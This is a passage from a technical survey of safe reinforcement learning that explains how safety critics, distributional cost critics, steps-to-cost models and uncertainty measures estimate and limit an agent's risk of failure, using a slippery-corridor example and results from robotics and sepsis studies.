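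Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic on an easier version of each task, where failures were acceptable, and then used it while the agent learned a harder version. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s before learning to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of attempts during the second phase, while an SAC agent without this critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of attempts. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, their method, SQRL, dropped it less often than any other method, but SAC became better at the task.

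The threshold changed the agent's behaviour as intended in the lava task. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it went between the pits. On other tasks, however, a slightly stricter threshold can make SQRL almost useless, as it did with the robot arm in the previous section.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold throughout training, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, and the data it learned from must cover every state and action that comes up later. They say they did not make these assumptions in their experiments.

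### The estimate depends on the policy

A safety critic estimates the probability of failure under the agent's current policy, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value describes safety under the best possible policy. If the agent's policy improves, the critic's old estimate is wrong.

The agent never slips in the dry corridor, but if it steps left or right at random, its probabilities of failure from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An agent on ice that always tries to move right has the same probabilities, so a critic that learns from random behaviour assigns the same risks to the dry corridor as to the icy one.

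| Action on the dry floor | Risk if the agent then acts at random | Risk if the agent then steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0 | 0 |

With the estimates in the middle column and a threshold of 0.1, the filter rejects every action except a step right from cell 3. In cells 1 and 2 the agent falls back on the least risky action, which is also to step right, so it now reaches the goal every time. If the critic is retrained on this new behaviour, it learns the estimates in the last column, and the filter blocks only the one action that leads into the water.

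Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic in this way. They worry that data from an early, unsafe policy would make safe actions look dangerous, because unsafe ones followed them. They therefore train the critic on a small store of recent episodes in which the filter was active.

Training the critic on recent episodes gives it few failures to learn from, and the better the filter works, the fewer there are. If one recorded step in a thousand leads to failure, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.001, so training does little to correct it. Old failures would provide more examples, but they come from a policy the agent no longer follows. SQRL partly compensates during practice by choosing actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, where the critic has most to learn.

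### Why overestimate the risk?

Because the agent looks for actions that appear safe, it tends to pick ones whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.25, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages only 0.20. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this effect in cost estimates and argues that it leads agents to mistake rewarding but unsafe actions for safe ones.

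The same errors matter less for reward, because reward estimates only need to rank the actions correctly, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out. To guard against these errors in cost estimates, its method trains several critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average estimate.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the overestimate into the training of a single critic. Their method, CSC, minimises the usual error in the recursion plus an extra term:

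α · ( average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions )

This lowers the estimated probability of failure for actions in the data and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. Where the policy chooses the same actions as those in the data, the two effects cancel. The largest overestimates are for actions that the policy is likely to choose but the agent has rarely tried, and they should shrink as the agent gathers experience of them. The pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues want to avoid comes instead from reckless episodes in the data, and it lasts as long as those episodes stay there.

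CSC also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Together, the two measures give a bound on the failure probability V of each new policy, which holds with high probability:

V ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε꜀/(1 − γ)²

- χ is the failure probability the designer allows.
- ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate.
- Δ is the average overestimate, which lowers the bound.
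- δ limits the size of a policy update, and ε꜀ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε꜀ = 0.01, the last term is 14, although V is a probability and can't exceed 1. The overestimate would have to average about 0.14 to cancel that term. The formula explains why overestimation helps, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular robot is safe.

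Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks with an allowed failure rate of 3%. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. The comparison included an agent that lost 10 points for every failure and one whose critic used an ensemble. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later than CSC.

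The critic did not eliminate failures, even with the allowed rate set to 0. It starts untrained and needs examples of failure to learn from, so the failure rate fell below the designer's limit only after about 500 episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues let these early failures happen in a practice environment, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept them in the real one.

The filter in CSC is stricter than its formula implies. In theory, the agent executes any action whose estimated risk is below a threshold that the algorithm recalculates every round. In the implementation, the agent draws 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold, so taken literally, the threshold never affects the choice.

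### Comparing risky steps with ordinary ones

A failure shows that the steps before it were risky, but a safe episode does not show that its steps were harmless. An agent can walk through cell 1 on ice and get lucky. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, therefore don't label anything as safe. Their classifier compares state-action pairs from unsafe episodes with random pairs from all episodes:

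F(s, a) = p(s, a | unsafe) · p(unsafe) / [ p(s, a | unsafe) · p(unsafe) + p(s, a) ]

By Bayes' theorem, the risk is then F/(1 − F), where F is the output. An output of 0.2, for example, means a risk of 0.25. The output can't go above 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 1.

The formula is accurate only if risky pairs have the same weight in training as in the agent's experience. If they make up 1% of experience but half of each training batch, a pair with a true risk of 1% gets F = 0.5 and an estimated risk of 1. Zhang and Guo's algorithm also stores only the last pair before each accident as a risky example. A classifier trained on these examples predicts the probability of failure on the next step. On the damp floor, it would predict 0.2 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2, unless the network generalises to earlier steps.

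The agent subtracts λ times the risk from each reward, and it ends the episode early if the next action has a risk above 0.9. To choose λ, Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises linearly during an unsafe episode. For a 100-step episode that starts at zero risk, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must then be above about 18. A threshold of 0.5 would lower this minimum to about 5, because more of the episode would count as risky.

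Risk in the corridor rises more steeply closer to the water. On the damp floor, the probability of failure for an agent that slips from cell 3 into the water goes from 0.012 to 0.059 to 0.247 and then to 1. A threshold of 0.9 would never stop the agent in time, even on ice. That threshold may work better for a robot that is losing its balance, since a fall often becomes nearly certain several steps before it happens.

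Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, with three million-step runs on each. It earned far more reward per accident than two standard methods that also learn without a model of the world. It was slightly behind a model-based method on two robots and ahead on the other two. Zhang and Guo present these results only as curves.

Contrastive learning can also make the opposite error and rate dangerous actions too highly. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing recorded futures. An agent that dies has no further future to record, so the comparison counts only the futures of survivors, and a reckless shortcut can look better than it is. The correction scales each future by the chance of surviving long enough to reach it, and needs only a one-bit signal that the agent has failed. It improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation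 and walking tasks.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

An action filter is of little use if every action the policy proposes is bad. Another option is to train a *recovery policy* solely to get out of danger, and let it take over when the risk is too high. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) does this in three stages. First, a robot moves at random among obstacles while a safety critic learns from its collisions. A recovery policy then learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk. Finally, a task policy learns to reach a target, and the recovery policy replaces any of the task policy's actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

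The two policies can conflict. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy drives it back, and the robot moves back and forth at the edge of the danger zone. Wang and colleagues therefore give the task policy a bonus in risky states for actions that point in the same direction as the recovery policy's, and a penalty for actions that oppose them. They tried two formulas for how the bonus grows with risk.

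To see what the task policy had learned for itself, they switched off the recovery policy after training.

| Task policy, acting alone | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without recovery | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Trained with recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| With recovery and bonus, first formula | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| With recovery and bonus, second formula | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Recovery halved the cost, and the bonus reduced it further with a small loss of reward. The bonus mattered less during training. The average ratio of reward to cost was 1.32 without recovery, 2.56 with it, and about 2.67 with either bonus.

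Wang and colleagues also compared three risk functions in the same system. A critic trained on random movement gave more reward and less cost than distance to the nearest obstacle, and distance did better than a critic trained on the recovery policy. They explain the first result by the fact that a critic takes the action into account and distance doesn't. This can't be the full explanation, because the critic trained on the recovery policy takes the action into account too. That critic may have done badly because its risk estimates were based on the assumption that a skilled recovery policy would take over, which makes states near obstacles look safe and delays the switch to that policy. A skilled recovery policy also has few collisions for the critic to learn from.

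Such systems are known to fail by switching to the safety policy too late. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), all the mistakes on one version of Cart-Pole happened after the safety policy had taken over, when it could no longer keep the pole upright. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on pretraining. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, and another led to more than 25.

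### How accurate are the estimates?

A risk estimate is *calibrated* if failures follow as often as it predicts. One in five states with an estimate of 0.2 should lead to failure. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual failure rates when the estimates are grouped into ranges.

A calibrated critic can still fail to distinguish safer states from riskier ones. If an agent visits the three middle cells of the damp corridor equally often, a critic that outputs 0.106 for each is perfectly calibrated, because that is their average risk, but its output doesn't distinguish cell 1 from cell 3.

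Most papers on safety critics report rewards and accidents but not calibration, so a good result could come from an accurate critic or from a well-chosen threshold. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that critics based on Hamilton-Jacobi values or barrier functions are not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe, and can therefore be inconsistent or too cautious.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) measured calibration for simulated cars and a cart-pole steered from camera images. The networks were typically overconfident, with predicted chances of safety that were too high when above one half and too low when below it. Fitting a correction curve to held-out data consistently reduced the error, even for predictions far into the future. The curve applies to the controller that produced the data, so an agent that is still learning would need to refit it.

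Testing the critic only on the actions an agent executes can also mislead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports how often a critic had rated the executed action safe on steps that turned out to be unsafe. This is the error that matters for safety, but the agent tends to choose actions that the critic rates safe, so nearly any unsafe step will count as a miss. The measure also leaves out harmless actions that the filter rejected. Having more candidate actions did help the agent. On a hopping-robot task, choosing from 16 actions instead of 1 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered the safety cost from 0.40 to 0.

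### Setting the threshold from past failures

If the estimates are unreliable, a designer can leave them unchanged and choose the threshold from data. *Conformal calibration* does this with n known unsafe actions that the critic didn't train on. To let through at most a share δ of unsafe actions, the designer sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position δ(n + 1), rounded down. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 0.05, that is the fifth-lowest score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applied the method to movements that had spilled the contents of a bottle, to decide when a robot should switch from its own plan to a fallback.

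The method's guarantee holds however poor the critic is, although a poor critic will lead it to reject many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) sets out the conditions. The new action must come from the same distribution as the calibration actions, which is no longer true once the policy changes. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer could have drawn. With 99 actions and δ = 0.05, about one set in twenty gives a threshold that lets through more than 9% of unsafe actions.

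Rare failures are a problem here too, because the designer needs at least 19 unsafe examples to use δ = 0.05 and 999 to use δ = 0.001. Confirming that a policy is safe also takes many episodes, since the agent has to complete about 300 without a failure before the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching rule while the system is running, which suits data that change over time. Such methods control only the long-run average of errors, so they can make several bad decisions in a row before the rule has adjusted enough.

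Other designers choose the threshold by trial. *SEVI* (2026) used 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task to set risk thresholds of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for three robot tasks. If these were true failure probabilities, the filter would accept actions that fail nearly half the time, so they are probably better treated as scores. Changing this threshold and a second one for epistemic uncertainty by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9% on every task, a much smaller effect than SQRL showed with the robot arm.

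An accurate warning helps only if the agent has a better option. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied language-model agents with a critic that triggers an intervention, such as a warning or a return to an earlier step, when the predicted chance of failure exceeds 0.6. A standard correction cut the calibration error by 44% for one critic and 58% for another. But calibration measures how well the critic predicts failure if the agent carries on. It doesn't measure the effect of intervening, which can interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. In cell 1 on ice, the agent could know its exact probability of failure and still have no safer way to the goal.

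### The same number for chance and ignorance

The veteran on the ice and the newcomer to an unknown corridor both have a failure probability of 0.25, so an accurate safety critic would output 0.25 for both. An agent could not tell from that output alone that the newcomer could learn more from a few careful steps.

The newcomer's 0.25 is at least a reasonable average, but in a state unlike anything in the training data, a low estimate may mean only that the critic was never trained on a failure near that state.

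Deliberate overestimation makes unfamiliar actions look riskier, which is usually the safer error. But the resulting estimate combines the chance of failure with the agent's uncertainty about that chance. With CSC, an estimate of 0.3 could belong to an action that fails three times in ten, or to one that fails once in twenty but that the agent has rarely tried. The agent should avoid the first, but trying the second under supervision might be useful.

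## What does a distribution add to a single risk number?

A failure probability of 0.25 leaves out how bad the accident would be and how soon it would happen. An agent can estimate the first with a distribution over an episode's total cost, and the second with a distribution over the time to failure. These distributions describe chance more fully than a single number does, but they don't measure how much the agent knows.

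### The worst tenth

Two states each have an expected future cost of 1. The cost from the first is always 1, while the cost from the second is 10 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others. A limit on expected cost treats them the same, although only the second can lead to a large cost.

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that the agent exceeds in at most a share α of episodes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes:

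CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 0 to α

| | Always 1 | 10 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

VaR at α = 0.1 ranks the second state as safer because nine in ten episodes from it have zero cost. At α = 0.05, that state's VaR jumps to 10. CVaR changes gradually with α and equals the expected cost at α = 1.

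In the corridor, where a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, CVaR adds no information to the failure probability f. The total cost is either 0 or 1, so f determines the whole distribution, and CVaR is f/α, capped at 1. With α = 0.1, the three middle cells of the damp floor get 1, 0.59 and 0.12. All three cells on ice get 1, although their failure probabilities differ. A designer who wants more caution can lower the limit on f.

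CVaR becomes useful when accidents differ in severity or can happen repeatedly. For example, the agent that climbs out of the icy water after every fall averages 3 falls from cell 1, but 11 in the worst tenth of episodes.

### Critics that learn the distribution of cost

A *distributional cost critic* estimates the distribution of future cost, so that an algorithm can limit CVaR. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why a limit on the average may not be enough. At each of two steps, an agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, which brings neither. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but its cost is 2 in 81% of episodes. The excess is only 0.05 here, but a limit on the average would also allow rare episodes with a very large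 cost.

Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, adds two networks to SAC. One estimates the average future cost Q and the other its variance V, both with Bellman recursions. If the costs follow a bell curve, then

CVaR_α = Q + [ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α ] · √V

where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The factor in brackets is about 1.75 for α = 0.1, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 0 for α = 1. The algorithm adjusts the penalty weight as other constrained algorithms do, but it compares the limit with the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost.

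They tested it on a simulated robot that has to get past a hazard to a goal, with a cost limit of 15.

| Agent | Average cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a limit on average cost | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The first agent met its limit, but the worst tenth of its episodes produced 99% of its total cost. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the average cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the four.

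Risk aversion can't explain all of the improvement. A limit on the worst 90% of episodes (α = 0.9) is almost the same as a limit on the average, yet with this limit the average cost fell from 14.3 to 4.2 and the return rose. Each method had only three training runs, so much of that difference may be luck.

The bell curve also fits rare, large costs poorly. The state with a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10 has a variance of 9, so the formula gives a CVaR of 6.3 for the worst tenth of outcomes, which is below the true value of 10. For the worst half, it overestimates the CVaR as 3.4 when the true value is 2.

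Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore tried a critic that doesn't assume a particular shape for the cost distribution. An *implicit quantile network* takes a fraction, such as 0.9, along with the state and action, and estimates the cost that 90% of episodes stay below. For the fraction 0.9, its training loss penalises an estimate that is too low about nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until only one outcome in ten lies above it. Averaging the network's outputs over random fractions between 1 − α and 1 gives an estimate of CVaR.

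In a game invented to compare the two critics, spies go on missions that bring in information (the reward) and leave traces (the cost). In one version, spies who learn too little have to retire after five missions, so total costs cluster around two values. The agent with the bell-curve critic met the CVaR limit only when α was about 0.7 or higher, while the agent with the quantile critic met it at every α tested.

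They then trained each method ten times on Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The results for reaching goals among hazards were as follows.

| Critic | Limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Average | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| Quantile | Average | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| Bell curve | Worst half | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Quantile | Worst half | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |

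The agent with the quantile critic met both limits, while the agent with the bell-curve critic met neither. The shape of the curve can't be the whole reason, because the bell-curve agent exceeded the limit on average cost by 62%, and the shape has no effect on the average (CVaR at α = 1). Yang and colleagues noticed that the penalty weight in the bell-curve agents soon settled at a small value, as it would if the policy were already safe, so these critics had probably underestimated even the average cost. The researchers themselves hypothesize that learning quantiles improves exploration and reduces overfitting.

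Limiting risk greatly reduced return on a harder task, where a simulated car has to press the right button among moving obstacles. The quantile agent kept the average cost of its worst half of outcomes to 20.1, but its return was only 0.6, compared with 21.4 for an agent with no constraint.

### Taking account of the cost so far

An agent that has nearly used up its cost limit should act more carefully than one in the same state that has incurred no cost. An ordinary policy takes only the state as input, so it can't make this distinction. In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) added an input that ranks the cost so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, against the costs the policy has usually incurred by the time it reaches that state.

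They estimated the benefit by a brute-force search over policies in a small world with ten steps and a cost limit of 15. If the limit applies to the average cost, the best ordinary policy and the best policy with the extra input both earn 15.00. If it applies to the worst half of episodes, they earn 12.07 and 14.40 respectively, and for the worst tenth, 9.40 and 13.93. The extra input helps most when the limit applies to rare, high-cost episodes.

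The RAC algorithm uses two distributional critics. One estimates future cost, as in WCSAC, and the other estimates the cost the agent has built up before reaching a state. The second critic uses an invertible function that turns a rank into a cost during training. When the agent acts, the inverse turns the actual cost into a rank.

In a four-room grid world, the trained policy became less likely to take a more rewarding but riskier route as this rank rose. On two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, RAC met the limit in all six tests, which covered the worst 10%, 50% and 90% of episodes. The original WCSAC met it in one, with a cost of exactly 25.0.

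However, RAC's returns were much worse, falling below WCSAC's in every test and below zero in five of the six. RAC also left a good part of its cost allowance unused, with tail costs between 8.7 and 20.0. One likely reason is that it adds a high estimate of past cost to a high estimate of future cost, and this sum can exceed the true tail of the total cost. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this step may lead to worse policies than necessary. Their comparison omits the version of WCSAC with a quantile critic.

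### Dead ends in intensive care

A *dead end* is a state from which the bad outcome can no longer be avoided, though it may still be many steps away. Doctors would like a warning before a patient reaches one, while other treatments could still help. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) uses distributional critics to give such warnings for patients with sepsis.

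They worked entirely from hospital records, since nobody can let an agent experiment on patients. The records covered 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died, with 42 measurements per hour and 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Their method, DistDeD, works as follows:

1. One critic learns from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. A second learns from a reward of +1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.
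2. Both are quantile networks. An extra training penalty stops them from overestimating the value of treatments that are missing from the records.
3. For each possible treatment, the method calculates the CVaR of both returns. Since low returns are the bad ones here, it averages over the lowest share α.
4. It issues a warning when the median CVaR over all treatments falls below a threshold for both critics.

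DistDeD gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than a previous method that used only average returns. But its warnings also came earlier for patients who survived, and some of these may have been false alarms. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which combines detections and false alarms over all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when the method perfectly separates the patients who died from those who survived.

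| | Average return only | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the extra penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone produced most of the improvement. Learning the whole distribution raised the area by only about 0.02 for a critic that already had the penalty.

This gain more likely came from the training method, which may give better estimates of the probability of death, than from information about the tail. A patient either dies or survives, so that probability determines the whole distribution, as with a fall in the corridor. If both kinds of critic were perfect, CVaR would separate the patients no better than the average does.

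Killian and colleagues make no claims about whether the treatments caused the outcomes, so the results don't show that acting on a warning would have saved anyone. They also say that nobody should use the method on its own to withhold treatment.

### Steps until the next accident

A distribution over total cost doesn't show when the cost will arrive. Mani and colleagues address this with a *steps-to-cost* model, which estimates the probability that the next unsafe state is one, two, three or more steps away. The model looks ahead only as far as a safety horizon H, which is much shorter than an episode. Training works as follows:

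1. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state the agent visited with the number of actions between it and the next unsafe state. If the agent starts in cell 2, moves to cell 3 and then slips three times, the four states on its path get the labels 4, 3, 2 and 1.
2. If the episode contains no unsafe state, every state gets the label H.
3. A neural network takes a state and outputs a probability for each label. A softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1.
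4. Training minimises the *negative log-likelihood*, which is −log of the probability that the network gave to the actual label. A label with a probability of 0.04 adds 3.2 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05.

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In a small world with separate cells, the model is therefore equivalent to a table of how often each label followed each state.

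One fall immediately labels every state on the way to it. With temporal-difference learning, the first fall changed only the estimate for cell 1.

For an agent that always tries to move right, the correct distributions over the next four steps are:

| Floor and cell | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | No fall in 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp, cell 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.768 |
| Damp, cell 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0128 | 0.947 |
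| Damp, cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Icy, cell 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Icy, cell 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Icy, cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 |

From cell 2 on the damp floor, the agent falls in at step 2 if it slips twice in a row, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It can fall in at step 4 in two ways, each with one successful step and three slips, with a combined probability of 0.0128.

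Cell 1 on the damp floor and cell 3 on ice have almost the same failure probability, 0.247 and 0.25, but their steps-to-cost distributions differ. Most of the risk in cell 1 is in the next step, while the earliest possible fall in cell 3 is three steps away, so a supervisor would still have time to intervene.

With H = 4, the label 4 covers both a fall at step 4 and no fall at all, so the model would put 0.96 rather than 0.947 on that label for damp cell 2. This ambiguity matters less with the much longer horizons used in practice.

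### Bins, recent policies and update times

A horizon of 80 steps would give the policy 80 extra numbers, so Mani and colleagues group steps into bins of four. They use a horizon of 80 for two Safety Gym tasks, which leaves 20 numbers, and a horizon of 40 for their other tasks, which leaves 10.

Bins discard some of the timing. A single bin for steps 1 to 4 reduces each row of the corridor table to one probability, that of falling in within four steps, which is 0.232 for damp cell 1 and 0.125 for icy cell 3. In a driving simulation, smaller bins worked better, and a longer horizon helped up to about 50 steps.

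Mani and colleagues train the model on recent episodes, kept in a buffer of fixed size that discards the oldest first. This is a compromise between learning only from the current policy and learning from all past episodes. With only the current policy, the agent would need many new episodes after every policy change to cover the states again. With all past episodes, many labels would come from policies that the agent no longer follows. Algorithms that already have a replay buffer store the labels there, and the others get a separate one.

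The policy receives the steps-to-cost model's output as part of its state, so updating the model while the policy is learning changes the policy's input for the same situation. Some algorithms, such as CPO, keep the policy fixed while they collect a batch of experience. For these, the model can update more often than the policy, and Mani and colleagues set the update interval to 100. Algorithms that change the policy at almost every step became unstable when the model updated frequently, so Mani and colleagues raised the interval to 20,000 for them.

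### The same output from different causes

Mani and colleagues argue that a single number can't represent the risks of exploration, the randomness of the environment and the agent's possible actions. A distribution reflects all three, but it combines them so that the agent can't separate them.

If half the episodes from cell 2 in a dry-floor buffer come from a policy that walks into the water and half from one that walks to the goal, the model learns a fall probability of 0.5, all of it at step 2. On the icy floor, with the usual policy and a long horizon, it also learns a total fall probability of 0.5 for cell 2, but these falls come from slips. The agent can remove the danger on the dry floor by never walking left, but it can't remove the danger on ice by choosing a direction.

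The timing differs in this case, since only half of the falls on ice come at step 2. But random steps on the dry floor and slips on ice get the same value from a safety critic, and they also produce the same steps-to-cost distribution.

Once old episodes are discarded and the buffer contains only episodes from the policy that walks to the goal, the model learns that the dry corridor, including cell 1, is perfectly safe. This is correct for that policy, but the agent will have no warning about the water if the policy changes. The permanent store of danger states used by Lipton and colleagues would preserve the warning, but its labels would no longer reflect how often the current policy falls in.

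The output also does not show how much data it is based on. One fall and one safe episode give a probability of 0.5, and so do a thousand of each. If the agent has started from cell 2 on the damp floor only ten times, there is a 58% chance that none of those attempts led to a fall within four steps, in which case a table of frequencies would show no risk. For a state the agent has never visited, the softmax still produces probabilities that add up to 1, based on what the network has learned about other states.

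Distributional cost critics have the same gap. Yang and colleagues attribute their cost distribution to aleatoric uncertainty, and suggest that future work use epistemic uncertainty to make training safer. Their method aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during training.

### When danger is far away but certain

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model has difficulty with long one-way paths to danger. Suppose the conveyor belt that carries the agent towards the water is 100 cells long. An agent that steps onto the belt at cell 90, 90 steps from the water, is certain to fall in, but a model with a horizon of 80 shows that cell as safe. The warning appears only after the agent can no longer get off. A safety critic without discounting would give cell 90 a risk of 1, and with γ = 0.99 it would still give 0.40.

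They consider such cases unusual for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, which is plausible for driving. The car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 m from a wall, could no longer stop, but it would crash in only 1.7 seconds. At ten decisions per second, that is 17 steps, well within a horizon of 40.

It is less plausible for medicine. A patient with sepsis may pass a dead end 50 hours before death. With hourly steps, a horizon of 40 would make the patient appear safe for the first ten of those hours. The critics in DistDeD use no discount or fixed horizon, so in principle they can detect a dead end however long before death it occurs.

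Steps-to-cost models also ignore the severity of an accident, as Mani and colleagues note. A car three steps from brushing a traffic cone would have the same distribution as a car three steps from hitting a pedestrian. A cost critic could distinguish the two cars if the designer gave the collisions different costs, but it would not show that either collision was three steps away.

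## How can a risk measure show what the agent does not know?

A risk measure can show how well the agent knows a risk if it gives a second number alongside the estimate. Suppose two agents have tried to cross the damp corridor from cell 2, where the true failure probability is 0.059. The first has made ten attempts and never fallen in, which happens to 55% of agents. The second has made 1,000 attempts and fallen in 59 times. Both started with a uniform prior, meaning that they considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k falls in n attempts, Bayes' rule gives

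estimated risk: m = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

variance of the estimate: m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

The square root of this variance is the standard deviation. The next attempt is also uncertain. If it counts as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, its variance splits into two parts, where p is the unknown failure probability:

m(1 − m) = E[ p(1 − p) ] + Var(p)

The first part, the average variance that would remain if the agent knew p, is aleatoric. The second, the variance of the estimate, is epistemic.

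| | 10 attempts, no falls | 1,000 attempts, 59 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.077 | 0.0075 |
| Chance that the true risk is above 0.1 | 31% | below 0.01% |
| Variance of the next outcome | 0.0764 | 0.0563 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.0705 | 0.0562 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0059 | 0.0001 |

Both estimates are below a limit of 0.1, but there is a 31% chance that the first agent's true risk is above it. This uncertainty is easy to miss in the variance split, because only 8% of the first agent's variance is epistemic. With a uniform prior, the epistemic share after n trials is always 1/(n + 3), whatever the results. Even an agent that has never tried the corridor would attribute two thirds of the variance to chance. For a safety decision, the standard deviation of the risk is more useful than the epistemic share.

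Counting visits works only if the agent can return to the same state many times. A robot with a camera almost never captures the same image twice, so it needs another way to measure its uncertainty.

### Distance to familiar states

An agent can measure how far its current state is from the states it has already experienced. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) bases the risk function of PI-SRL, the authors' 2012 method, entirely on this distance. A state's risk is 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than a threshold θ, and 1 otherwise.

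1. A baseline controller, which is safe but far from optimal, performs the task. The agent stores its states and actions, and copies the stored action whenever it is in a familiar state.
2. Once the agent can imitate the controller, it adds random noise to its actions to look for better ones. The designer sets the size of the noise, σ.
3. If the agent enters an unfamiliar state, the controller takes over until the agent is back in familiar territory.
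4. The agent stores new states and better actions, but only from episodes that score nearly as well as the best one so far.

García and Fernández set θ to the average distance that the controller covers in one step.

In a simulated parking task, a car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage. With σ = 0.0009, it never hit anything in 500 trials, but it parked only slightly better than the controller. With σ = 0.09, it earned the highest reward but collided 79 times on average. In one of these runs, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward.

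Unlike a safety critic, this risk function needs no examples of failure. García and Fernández also tested a method that learns the probability of failure, using a business simulator in which failure means bankruptcy. Too few bankruptcies occurred for this method to learn its risk function. PI-SRL at a high noise setting made more profit with fewer bankruptcies.

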